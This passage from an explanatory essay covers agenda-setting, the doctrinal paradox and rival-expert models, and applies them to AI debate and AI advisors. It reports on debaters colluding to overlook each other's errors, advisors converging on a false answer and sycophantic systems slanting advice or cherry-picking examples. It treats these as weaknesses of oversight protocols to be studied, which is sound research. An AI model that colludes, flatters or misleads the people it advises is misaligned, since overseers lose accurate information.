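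The order of the claims also matters if the council treats its earlier findings as binding. If it first decides that the reservoir would work and that the city can pay, it is committed to building. If it rejects the reservoir first and then finds that it would work, it has to conclude that the city can't pay, although two of the three members think the city can. The council ends up building the reservoir in only two of the six possible orders, the ones that put "build" last. The order can therefore determine the outcome even when there is no majority cycle among the policies.

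### Could a better voting rule prevent this?

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. No rule can turn the members' answers on connected claims into a complete and logically coherent set of answers for the group while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for any coherent answers the members give, give no member special weight, and treat all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same result.

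They also listed ways to avoid the problem, each of which gives something up. The problem disappears if the members happen to fit in a left-to-right order where, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. Otherwise, the group can give one person authority, perhaps only to resolve conflicts, rank some claims above others, as the premise-based procedure does, or require more than a majority. With three claims on the list, including "build", List and Pettit's formula requires support from more than two thirds, which in a council of three means everyone. In the water case, the members wouldn't reach a verdict on any of the three claims, and the fallback would stay in force.

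Dietrich asked which rules would give the same answers whatever list the agenda setter chose. In his opening example, most members of a central bank's board think that prices won't rise, but the chair wants the board on record as expecting that they will. So the chair drops that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would mean rising prices. A different majority says yes to each, which commits the board to a forecast that most of its members reject and that it never voted on.

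He then defined three kinds of immunity.

Basic insensitivity means that a group gives the same answer to a claim whichever list the claim appears on. A council lacks this property if it follows its findings on the premises whenever it has them. It says no when building is the only claim on the list, but yes once the staff add the other two claims.

Full insensitivity also protects answers that the list implies but does not put to a vote. The central bank's chair exploited the lack of full insensitivity. Staff do the same when they ask whether the reservoir would work and whether the city can pay, but never whether to build it.

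Focal insensitivity protects only answers that every member supports, whether explicit or implied. If the company votes on the reasons, it violates this condition, because it ends up with a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

Basic insensitivity requires what Dietrich calls independence, meaning that the group's answer to a claim depends only on the members' answers to that claim. The premise-based procedure does not satisfy independence. If Costa came to doubt that the city could pay, every member's answer on whether to build would stay the same, but the council's would change from yes to no.

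Focal insensitivity is equivalent to implicit consensus preservation, provided that the group also adopts any set of answers that all its members share. Implicit consensus preservation requires the group's answers to imply anything that every member's answers imply. Suppose everyone on the council expects a water shortage, but Ahmed blames drought, Brandt blames population growth and Costa blames leaking pipes. A majority rejects each cause, so the council denies all three, although every member accepts one of them. Dietrich proved that the condition is equivalent to requiring the group's full set of answers to match some member's, though it can be a different member each time. It holds for the list in the reservoir case, where the two yes answers match Brandt's, but not in the company, where the three yes answers match nobody's.

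His main theorem covers groups of three or more whose rule must accept any coherent answers and return coherent ones. Any such rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular member's answers always become the group's, unless the list has at most two issues or is "nested", meaning that each claim implies the next. An example of a nested list is "the reservoir will cost at most 50 million", "at most 70 million" and "at most 90 million". On a nested list, majority voting returns the answers of the member with the middle estimate.

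| What the setter must be unable to reverse | What Dietrich's results leave |
|---|---|
| Answers to claims on both lists | Only dictatorship on some lists, such as full pairwise comparisons of three or more options |
| Implied answers as well | Only dictatorship, or a rule that ignores the members, on any list with more than one issue |
| Answers that every member supports | Other rules remain possible |
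| Answers to claims on both lists, and all unanimous answers | Only dictatorship, unless the list is nested or has at most two issues |

The first and last rows also assume that the group adopts any set of answers its members all share. For the three water claims, a voting rule can satisfy basic insensitivity alone without a dictator. For example, the council could accept a claim only if all three members accept it, and otherwise reject it. Adding or removing one of these claims would then never change the answer to another. But one member's doubt could stop the reservoir, and in this case the council would reject both premises even though every member accepts at least one.

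These theorems require protection against every possible combination of opinions, so a council whose members mostly agree may never meet a case where the list matters. They show when a setter could change the outcome, and Dietrich leaves open whether a setter would. He also allows for limits on which lists the setter can choose. For example, a standing order that every debate must end with a vote on the resolution itself, and that this vote alone decides, would stop the staff from reversing the answer on the resolution by rewriting the list. But the theorems understate the setter's power in one respect, because Dietrich assumes that the agenda doesn't change members' own judgements, and debates are meant to change them.

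### Deciding by reasons or by the whole resolution

A council that debates claims in public might reasonably feel bound by its findings. According to Kornhauser and Sager, Philip Pettit argues that a group may impose a decision on its members only if it has committed itself to the reasons for that decision and has let members contest them. When reasons and outcomes conflict, he thinks the group should follow the reasons.

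Kornhauser and Sager think this is wrong as a general rule. In one of their examples, a panel of three experts decides on drastic cuts in car emissions, which everyone agrees are justified only if warming will be severe and new technology won't prevent it. Two of the experts accept each claim, but only one accepts both. If that expert is only mildly confident and the other two are nearly certain that the cuts are unnecessary, a single vote on the cuts seems more likely to be right than separate votes on the two claims. With other levels of confidence, the separate votes look better.

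Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz proved that neither voting on the conclusion nor voting on the reasons for it is always better at finding the truth, if every judge is equally likely to be right on each issue. According to Rabinowicz, voting on the conclusion is never worse at avoiding wrongful approvals, and voting on the reasons is never worse at avoiding wrongful rejections. A council that worries more about building a useless reservoir than about failing to build a useful one therefore has some reason to vote on the conclusion.

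It can also be unclear what counts as a reason. The law lists the issues in a contract case, but a legislature has no such list. Kornhauser and Sager point out that a legislature's procedural rules determine, through a largely arbitrary sequence of motions, whether members take up questions together or separately. List and Pettit likewise accept that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For example, someone who is sure that the city can't afford any large project will start from that belief and use it to judge the estimates.

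In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) propose that judges discuss which method to use and then vote on it, in what they call a "metavote". In a council, a metavote would also make the choice of method visible, and it would tend to protect the majority on the resolution. For example, Ahmed and Costa both oppose the reservoir, and if they care mainly about the outcome, they have the votes to insist on deciding the whole question.

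### The organiser's list of contested claims

Suppose the staff's briefing assumes the reservoir would work and lists only its affordability as a contested claim. The members find by two to one that the city can pay, so the council builds it. Costa casts a deciding vote, despite thinking the reservoir would fail. If the staff instead list only the claim that the reservoir would work, Ahmed, who thinks the city can't pay, casts a deciding vote. With these members, the staff can list either claim or both and still get a reservoir, as long as the council's findings decide the matter.

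Members can protect themselves if they foresee the result. Costa could vote, against his own judgement, that the city can't pay, and the reservoir proposal would fail. But the council would have a false record of what its members believe about the budget, which might matter in the next debate. A more honest safeguard is to debate the claims and then vote on the resolution, with every member free to reject what the briefing took as given. The staff's list could still influence the result by directing members' attention, but it couldn't turn a majority against building into a decision to build.

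### When one person judges

The doctrinal paradox needs at least three people, so it cannot arise when a city manager judges the debate alone. A manager who firmly believes that the reservoir would work and that the city can pay will also believe that it should be built, whether the staff ask about the parts, the whole or the four combinations. This is a dictatorship in Dietrich's sense, but here the manager is meant to decide alone.

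Few beliefs about reservoirs are that firm. Suppose the manager is 70% confident of each claim and the two are independent, so the chance that both are true is 49%. If the manager accepts whatever seems more likely than not, the staff get two yeses by asking about the claims separately and a no by asking whether both are true. Kornhauser and Sager note that civil trials seem to decide facts claim by claim in this way, even where the laws of probability favor the opposite verdict. The chance that every claim is true falls as claims are added. Someone who is 90% sure of each of seven independent claims should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false.

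The chance that both claims are true can be as high as 70% if they tend to be true together, and as low as 40% if they tend to exclude each other. The manager can avoid the inconsistency by estimating the probability of the whole resolution, but that doesn't help if the briefing has already removed one of the claims from dispute. A manager who assumes the reservoir would work, and debates only the money, will put the case for building at 70% instead of 49%.

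## What the theory of AI debate assumes about the question

Several theorems show that debate can lead a judge to the truth, but each starts from a question that somebody has already written, and "truth" means the true answer to that question. The theorems therefore don't show that two capable advisors would correct a briefing that treats a doubtful claim as settled.

Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both agents will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. A lie here is a false answer to the question or a false statement supporting one. A question such as "Should the city build a reservoir?" is neither, so no agent can refute it, even if it misleads the council about its choices.

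The main theorem of Irving and colleagues covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For any such problem, some judge limited to quick calculations will reach the right answer if both debaters play perfectly. For example, to count the prime numbers up to a million, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about twenty steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The method would work the same way even if the person asking needed to know something else. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because they don't expect practical AI systems to reach the theoretical limit.

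An open question lets the advisors propose their own answers, while the resolution "that the city build a reservoir" allows only yes or no. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation, and the judge can rank any two destinations. Two statements are enough to find the best one. Bob wins if he can name a better place than Alice did, so Alice has to start with the best. The city manager, who ranks higher prices first, could therefore ask "What should the city do about water?" An advisor who proposed the reservoir would lose to one who proposed higher prices, even if the staff had never thought of prices.

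Open answers work less well when Ahmed, Brandt and Costa judge together by majority vote. No option beats all the others, so the second speaker can always name one that at least two judges prefer to the opening answer, and the result doesn't show which option is best. The argument from the vacation example therefore only works if the judge has a consistent ranking.

### Questions that favour one side

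Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, treat the question as part of the design. Their designer controls the question, the permitted answers, the rules for arguing and stopping, the choice of which fact the judge checks, and the debaters' rewards. They note that the designer, the judge and the person who selects the question may be the same person or different people. They measure a debate by its error, which is the distance between the winning answer and the true answer. A debate on the reservoir could have an error of zero because "no" wins and is right, even though the city still needs a price rise that nobody proposed. One of their example questions is which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial, and someone must first have chosen those two policies.

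One simple model of AI debate describes the world as a long list of facts. In each round, each debater reveals one fact, which the judge can verify. The judge updates correctly on every fact but ignores why the debater chose it. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the true answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more fact, the judge's error can be as large as possible.

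The worst cases include what Kovařík and Carey call unfair questions, where one side needs a much longer argument than the other. Suppose the resolution is that the reservoir would meet seven conditions, such as stable ground and enough rain, and it would in fact meet them all. The manager initially gives each condition an even chance. The honest advisor has to establish all seven, one per round, while the opponent only has to talk about something else. After four rounds, three conditions remain open, and the manager puts the chance that all seven hold at one in eight. After seven rounds, the manager would be certain. Staff who choose the number of conditions and rounds can therefore decide the result without writing anything false. Keeping a demanding resolution whole and the debate short helps to defeat it, whereas splitting it into parts helped it pass when the council voted on claims.

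The shortage of time also matters when each argument is independent evidence and the judge adds them up. Suppose there are three arguments for the reservoir, each with a weight of 2, and ten against it, each with a weight of 1. The weights are natural logarithms of the odds, and the manager starts at even odds. In three rounds, each advisor makes their three best arguments, so the total is 6 − 3 = 3 and the manager is about 95% confident in the reservoir. With all thirteen arguments, the total would be 6 − 10 = −4 and the manager's confidence would be about 2%. Questions about projects with a few large benefits and many small, scattered drawbacks follow this pattern.

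Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for such failures by reversing the order of the speakers. If the result changes a great deal, the debate is probably far from the truth. The seven-condition debate would pass this check because the opponent can avoid the subject in either position. Kovařík and Carey also describe a biased judge as one who starts from the wrong probabilities, and the staff's briefing is an obvious source of those.

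*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for yes-or-no problems that penalises fragile arguments. Everyone first agrees on a rule for combining smaller claims into a verdict. One debater, Alice, splits the original claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The other, Bob, can either pick one of them to dispute further or show that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that a small error in the smaller claims would reverse the verdict.

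In one example from the theory of AI debate, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she relies on. Bob can check one of those at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. Eleven independent debates would catch her about 96% of the time. If Alice had said that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could change the verdict, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by pointing out that the verdict could change with a single mistake.

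A rule that requires every smaller claim to be true is the hard case because its sensitivity equals the number of claims. If one of seven conditions is false, a random pick finds it only one time in seven. If the limit on sensitivity is four, an advisor who defends all seven together loses even if every one holds. Grouping them in pairs, and then pairs of pairs, would bring the sensitivity under the limit, but the chance of finding a single false condition would fall to one in eight. The opposing advisor only has to name one condition that fails. Under this protocol, the unfair question therefore takes longer to debate.

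Li and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win whatever the opponent does, with near certainty after enough repetitions, if the problem splits into claims in a stable enough way. In this result, an answer is "correct" if it follows from the judge's own answers to the smallest claims, combined by an agreed rule. If the staff's rule is to build the reservoir when it would work and the city can pay, the debate tests whether both conditions hold. An advisor who thinks the rule should also mention cheaper alternatives cannot argue for that within the debate. A debate that takes less of the judge's time has the same limit. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how few queries a judge needs to make of the debate transcript, and their judge also only decides between competing solutions.

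### Options that every advisor leaves out

Heckett and Conitzer assume two agents who each argue for one of two courses of action, and leave debates among three or more for future work. In their minimum-wage example, a politician judges between two economists who each submit four examples. One economist has 32 cases and can choose the four in 35,960 ways, while the other has 8 cases and can choose in only 70. If the economists know each other's cases, the politician can announce a rule that picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. If they don't, a randomly chosen ranking of all the possible submissions would be wrong about 0.2% of the time on average. However, finding a perfect rule, or even telling whether one exists, is computationally hard in general.

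These error rates measure only how often the worse of the two agents wins. If the two options are the reservoir and rationing, the error rate is zero when the better one always wins, even if the manager would have preferred higher prices to both.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) makes this limit part of the rules. Each advisor commits to an answer after seeing the earlier ones. If the answers differ, the advisors present evidence and the human chooses one of them. If they all agree, there is no debate and the human has to accept the shared answer. So if one advisor commits to the reservoir and the other to delay, the manager can't choose higher prices, even if the manager has already thought of that option. If both commit to delay, the manager has to accept it without hearing an argument.

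The restriction is meant to discourage pandering. Suppose there is only one advisor, who mainly wants the human to pick its answer, and the human is free to pick anything. If the truth seems unlikely to the human and the evidence can't overcome this, the advisor does better by endorsing what the human already believes. Allowing the human to accept only the advisor's answer removes this incentive, but it also gives the advisor control over the options.

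Rival advisors don't reliably fix this. In Sornwanee's model, advisors whose answer wins share the credit, and each also cares slightly about whether the human is right. When there are two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support, and the advisors slightly prefer the human to be wrong, they all tell the truth if their number is even and all give the false answer if it is odd.

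With two advisors, the true answer wins if they disagree because its evidence is slightly stronger, so neither wants to be the only one giving the false answer. With three, there can't be a tie, two advisors can always produce more evidence than one, and any two would rather form a majority for the false answer. The first advisor foresees this and gives the false answer, and the others agree, so the human never hears the truth. If the truth is slightly harder to support and the advisors slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses and an odd number of advisors tells the truth.

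This result is fragile because it depends on tiny preferences, on advisors who look ahead perfectly, and on a human who ignores how they selected their evidence. It isn't a good reason for a council to hire an even number of advisors. But even without those assumptions, an option that no advisor names cannot win under rules like these, whether the staff excluded it, the advisors share a blind spot, or each of them found it safer to repeat an earlier answer.

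### Who decides which claims to dispute

In a debate, the opponent decides what to attack. Irving and colleagues say that finding a flaw in one of the other side's arguments should be enough to win, which keeps debates short. If Alice says that the first error in a proof thousands of pages long is in a particular lemma, she accepts everything before it, and the judge has to check only that lemma.

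Silence can therefore count as agreement. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, before a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob doesn't use his pixel to prove her wrong, he has admitted that she is right. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model doesn't treat silence as an admission, which is why the opponent of the seven conditions could win by avoiding them. A judge who reasoned that the opponent could have won easily by attacking a false condition would have believed all seven. Accepting whatever goes unchallenged is thus a rule that somebody has to adopt, and it makes a great difference when the question is unfair.

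Letting advisors dispute the staff's briefing helps only if one of them gains by doing so. Suppose the briefing falsely says that households won't use less water if the price goes up. Whether an advisor disputes this depends on which options the staff picked.

| The debate | Who gains by refuting the claim |
|---|---|
| Higher prices or the reservoir | The advocate of higher prices |
| Build the reservoir, yes or no | The advocate of "no" |
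| The reservoir or rationing | Probably nobody |

When two advocates argue for competing options, each has a reason to mention facts that favour their own option, but neither has a reason to mention a fact that hurts both equally. If higher prices would reduce demand, the reservoir and rationing both look less necessary, so neither advocate gains an advantage by refuting the staff's claim to the contrary. Yet a manager would need that fact more than any other to notice that the staff had left out a better option. A question setter can therefore protect a claim from dispute by choosing the options, without forbidding anyone to dispute it.

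Debate can correct the setter if the rules let an advisor attack the question, the advisor gains by doing so, and the judge can follow the attack. In the reservoir debate with a yes-or-no answer, an advisor does gain, though a successful attack still wouldn't bring in a price rise. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges reward justified admissions of ignorance and punish misleading behaviour, even if the debate then leaves the original question unanswered. Such an instruction could give an advisor a reason to attack the resolution itself.

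An attack on an argument can fail even when everyone wants to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) discuss arguments that a debater has split into many smaller claims, only one of which is false, and neither debater can feasibly work out which. A demand forecast built from hundreds of assumptions might be like this. Bob may be sure that the forecast is wrong but unable to identify the false assumption. In their protocol, he gives probabilities instead of locating the flaw, but the protocol works only for arguments that a few small errors wouldn't overturn.

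Advisors can also agree to ignore each other's mistakes. Kovařík and Carey warn that debaters have a reason to do this if both earn a reward when both answers seem good. Strictly opposed rewards remove this motive, but they don't help when both advisors accept a premise that the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues raise this as a worry about judges who start with false beliefs, since a debate follows one line of argument and may never return to the shared premise. The worry applies equally when the judge is right. The manager might know from experience that the briefing exaggerates the demand for water, and still hear both advisors accept the figure.

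### Rival experts in economics

Economists studied rival advisors long before anyone proposed AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, consider people who can withhold information but can't make false claims, because the decision-maker can check what they report. A shrewd decision-maker may not need rival advisors. If a construction firm says only that the reservoir will cost "at most 90 million", the manager can assume that it will cost 90 million, since the firm would have announced a lower figure if it could. This requires the manager to know what the firm has information about and what it wants.

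Competition matters more when the decision-maker is less shrewd. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally enough to lead such a decision-maker to the right choice, but that it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Roughly, whenever the manager is about to make a mistake, some party must prefer the choice the manager would make with all the facts. A debate between an advisor who favors the reservoir and one who favors rationing doesn't meet this condition if the right choice is higher prices and neither advisor wants them.

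The decision-maker's problem is harder when she can't check anything the advisors say. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who chooses a point on a line, such as a budget, after hearing from two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts, but each wants a somewhat different budget from hers. If both want to spend more than she does, she never gains by consulting both instead of one. If one wants to spend more and the other less, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. So a council that hires two advisors with the same leaning may as well hire one, and whoever picks the advisors has some of the same power as whoever writes the question.

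Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that a decision-maker can learn much more from biased advisers when the question has several dimensions. Suppose the manager must choose the price of water and the size of a reservoir. A construction firm agrees with the manager about the price but wants a larger reservoir. A tenants' group agrees about the reservoir but wants a lower price. The manager should ask the firm only about the price and the group only about the reservoir. If the group answers honestly, the firm can't change the size of the reservoir, and lying about the price would only get it a price it likes less. The same reasoning keeps the group honest.

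Few experts are impartial about half the question, so in Battaglini's construction each expert is asked about the particular mixture of price and size on which that expert has no reason to pull the manager away from the best choice. This works however strong the biases are, provided that they don't point along the same line. It can't work on a single dimension, because every bias then points along the same line. A setter who reduces the water problem to "how much should the city spend?" therefore loses this way of getting honest answers from biased experts.

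The construction works only if the manager knows the direction of each expert's bias, the experts don't coordinate, and both experts know the facts exactly. In a later paper, *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004), Battaglini found that full revelation is never possible when experts have imperfect information, though the result can come close as their information improves.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-Sender Cheap Talk with Restricted State Spaces*, raised the more damaging objection that Battaglini assumes any combination of answers is possible. Real policies have limits, such as a legal maximum price or the size of a valley, so the firm's lie and the group's honest answer might together describe a situation that can't exist. The manager would know that someone had lied but not who, and would have to choose something that might suit the liar. Ambrus and Takahashi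 proved that when the options are limited in this way, no arrangement gets the whole truth if the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions. A setter who caps the options may therefore also make the advice less honest.

This conflicts with Ali and colleagues' voting results, in which extra dimensions strengthened the setter. So bundling price, reservoir size and garden watering into one question may help a single official learn from biased advisors, but it may also help a setter manipulate a council. Which effect matters more depends on who judges and on whether ignorance or disagreement is the bigger problem.

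*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies the economists' approach to AI advisors. It considers a user who talks to several AI systems whose goals all differ somewhat from the user's. Competition among the systems can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system if the user's goals are roughly a weighted average of the systems' goals. Suppose the manager cares about cost, security of supply and fairness to poor households. If one advisor optimizes only for cost and another only for security, no average of their goals includes fairness. Adding advisors with more varied goals makes the condition easier to meet, but someone has to notice that fairness is missing.

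### Advisors who lean towards the asker

Besides having biases of its own, an AI advisor may tilt its answer towards what the person asking hopes to hear. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI system that has more information than the person it advises and whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off that person feels. The system therefore slants its advice towards what the person would like to believe.

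People who understand this can discount the predictable part of the flattery, but they still learn less, because the system's messages now vary less with the facts. A manager who loves reservoirs and hears "build" whether the case is good or middling cannot tell which it is. People who underestimate the slant mistake it for information, and their political preferences start to distort their factual beliefs. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get better and less slanted advice. The distortion does the most harm when a person's preferences and prior beliefs conflict, for example when a manager wants a reservoir but suspects it would not work.

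Debate might help here, because a rival can expose the flattery. But two advisors who want to win also want to please the same judge. If the wording of a resolution reveals what the manager hopes to hear, both may lean the same way. When experts lean the same way, Krishna and Morgan's decision-maker gains nothing from the second one. Neither model covers this combination, so the parallel is only suggestive. An assigned debate at least obliges one advisor to argue for the unwelcome answer, but it doesn't oblige anyone to argue for an unwelcome option outside the resolution.

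A chatbot can flatter a user without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. The user treats each example as fresh evidence and becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. A manager who asks for cases in which reservoirs solved shortages could receive ten genuine ones and learn nothing from them about how often reservoirs fail.

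How much this matters in practice is less clear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers recorded which way people leaned and randomly assigned them to an ordinary AI chat, a chat with a system prompted to be more sycophantic, or no chat. Even the ordinary system framed its advice in favour of people's initial leanings, yet on average it made their choices less polarised. Advice that leans towards the asker can apparently still change some minds, as long as the advisor also discusses the other side.

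## Experiments with committees whose agenda someone else controlled

The theorems about agendas assume that members have fixed preferences and vote by a known rule. Real members talk to each other, lose track of what the next vote will be about, and may resent a chair who arranges the agenda to suit herself. Since the 1970s, experimenters have put people, and lately language models, into committees where someone else controls the agenda, to see how much of the theory still holds.

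### A flying club and its fleet

Michael Levine and Charles Plott belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet. Preliminary meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and the club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Members held strong and conflicting opinions. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978).

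A club choosing among a few hundred possible fleets can't compare them two at a time in one evening, since 300 options would take 299 votes. Somebody has to sort the options into groups so that each vote eliminates many at once. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, claim that these groupings are a major influence on what a committee chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to model mathematically. They support the claim with the model, an application to a real decision, and several series of experiments.

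Suppose the water council's staff group its four options into two pairs, which they can do in three ways. The council votes on which pair to keep, then chooses between the two options in it. The result depends on how members decide between pairs. They might vote for the pair that contains their favourite, vote against the pair that contains their least favourite, or work out which option would win in each pair.

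| Pairs in the opening vote | Members back their favourite | Members avoid their worst | Members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| price and ration, or build and delay | ration | ration | ration |
| price and build, or ration and delay | price | price | ration |
| price and delay, or ration and build | build | price | price |

If members back their favourites, the staff can get rationing, higher prices or the reservoir by choosing which options to pair. They can also make each pairing sound natural, for example by asking "Should we use less water?" to group higher prices with rationing. But if members are trying to avoid their worst option, staff who want the reservoir and pair higher prices with delay will end up with higher prices. So the agenda setter needs to know how members vote as well as what they want.

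Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances, it seems possible to control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They added that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or exactly what principles the agenda's influence depended on.

The early experiments severely restricted conversation among committee members. Members who can talk freely might notice how the agenda affects them and coordinate their votes to counter it. Several theories and some related experimental results also suggested that the agenda would matter less as members communicated more. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (Cohen, Levine and Plott, 1978) therefore introduced a new setting, called the chocolate pizza design, to make group discussion easier. The agenda was still a predominant factor in the final choice.

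These studies are some evidence that a good discussion doesn't neutralise a slanted agenda, though the same small team produced all of them. They bear less directly on AI advisors. Experimenters commonly pay members according to what the group chooses, so that the members' preferences are known and no argument about the merits can change them. This isolates the effect of the agenda, but it also removes most of what a policy debate is for. An official who hears two advisors may end up ranking the options differently, and these experiments can't show whether the agenda would matter more or less to that official.

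### One member with the sole right to propose changes

Levine and Plott studied agendas designed for a meeting. Legislatures also give some people power during the meeting. Committees of the US House of Representatives, for instance, can sometimes block amendments to their bills under a "closed rule." Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, tested a version of this rule in which only one member, the convener, could propose amendments. Everyone could still discuss the motion, and it needed a majority to pass.

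Five-person committees of business students at the University of Chicago had to choose a point on a plane, much as a council might choose a water price and a reservoir size together. Each member had a favourite point and scored more the closer the committee's choice was to it. The scores counted towards a course grade, but each student competed only with students who held the same position in other committees, so helping a colleague did not in itself lower a student's grade.

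Kormendi and Plott arranged the members' favourite points so that member 2's would beat any other point in a straight majority vote. A committee that passed nothing got a fallback far from every member's favourite. The results cover 20 committees.

| Who could propose amendments | Committees | Distance from member 2's favourite to the convener's | Average distance from member 2's favourite to the outcome |
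|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 7 | no convener | about 2 |
| Member 3 only | 5 | 47 | about 10 |
| Member 4 only | 8 | 131 | about 50 |

With open amendments, the committees found the majority's choice almost exactly. The voting theorems imply this kind of protection when a Condorcet winner exists, but it seems to depend on members caring about the result. In an earlier experiment by Fiorina and Plott with the same preferences, committees playing for small sums of money ended up more than 20 units from the majority's choice on average.

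Letting only member 4 propose amendments moved the outcome a little over a third of the way towards that member's favourite. That is a large effect for a procedural change, but much smaller than the theory of take-it-or-leave-it offers would predict. All five members would have preferred member 4's favourite to the fallback, so a setter who makes one final proposal, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model, would have demanded that point and got it. None of the eight conveners managed this, and one committee chose member 2's favourite exactly.

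This is probably because members could keep talking and refuse to vote for a motion until the convener changed it. Kormendi and Plott had predicted only that the result would lie on the line between the two favourites. On average it fell within about five units of that line, but the prediction would have been just as accurate if the conveners had got everything they wanted or nothing.

In the water case, the closest counterpart to the convener is a staff member who alone can redraft the resolution during the council's debate. The experiment suggests that a council keeps a good deal of power as long as it can refuse to vote. The comparison is limited, though, because the conveners were voting members, which staff usually aren't. Every committee also had an option that could beat all the others, so the results don't show how people behave in a majority cycle. The committees met without an experimenter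 in the room, so the researchers could make private deals unlikely but couldn't rule them out.

### A chair who only sets the order

In theory, control over the order of votes matters when it affects which options are voted on against each other. A chair who only sets the order of separate yes-or-no votes on unrelated proposals should gain nothing if members are selfish, foresee the later votes and can't make binding promises. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020) tested this prediction in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*.

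The committees had three members and voted on three proposals in turn. Each proposal gave six points to one member and took two points from each of the others, and any number could pass. A committee of selfish members should reject all three. The last proposal fails because two members would lose points and have nothing left to gain by supporting it. Nobody can then expect a reward for supporting the second proposal, so it fails too, and the first fails for the same reason.

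If all three proposals pass, each member ends up two points ahead. If only the first two pass, the members they benefit gain four points each and the third member loses four. A member who votes early for someone else's proposal therefore risks not having the favour returned, and the member whose proposal comes last takes the biggest risk.

The experiment involved 225 people at the University of Konstanz. In some sessions a computer chose the order at random, and in others a member serving as chair chose it. The researchers also varied whether members saw each person's vote or only the result. Participants played twelve times and changed partners between rounds, so no one could build a reputation. They could not communicate.

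Members traded votes, which favoured the early proposals, and chairs took advantage by putting the proposals in an order that suited them. Members who benefited from the chosen order voted more often for the chair's proposal, and those who did badly voted for it less often, but this punishment was too weak to deter the chairs. Chairs softened the effect by returning favours more often than other members did. More proposals passed with a chair than with a random order, and since each one added two points overall, the group did slightly better.

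Manipulating the order of the agenda worked best when individual votes were public. Members could see who had supported them, which made it easier to trade votes, and opposing the chair's proposal became riskier because the chair could see who had done it. Members punished the chair mostly when ballots were secret. A council that publishes every vote to be accountable may therefore give more power to whoever sets its agenda.

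For officials, the lesson applies to a series of debates. If the council hears AI advisors on a reservoir, a park and a bus route on the same evening, staff could help the park by putting it first, even if the wording is neutral and the projects are unrelated. The experiment probably understates how much members would trade, since real councillors know each other for years and can make promises. But the students who lose two points have no voters to answer to, and a councillor might find it hard to explain supporting an unpopular project to gain someone's goodwill.

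### A language model that makes the only offer

An AI system could also control the agenda. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had copies of one language model play three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative chose the only offer that went to a vote. If the offer failed, every group received its fallback.

The first study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compare majority rule with unanimity. In twelve of its games, the groups' interests conflicted, and only one of the eight available plans improved on the fallback for all three groups. Ali ran each of these games in two versions under each rule, for 24 results per rule. Under majority rule, 15 new plans passed, and each left some group worse off than under the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped all three groups.

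Unanimity prevented the harm but produced few agreements. All 24 unanimity results had an available plan that would have suited everyone, but the representative who controlled the agenda put it to a vote only twice, and the other two representatives never suggested it.

A second set of experiments looked at this failure more closely, using a smaller menu of four plans and a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Before the offer, the representative who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a plan. One game had these payoffs:

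| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| The plan offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| A plan nobody raised | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that gave its own group 77 points. The requester's group would have lost nine points under that plan, so its representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. A competent proposer would have offered a plan that nobody raised, which all three groups had reason to accept and which would have given the proposer's group 57 points instead of 41.

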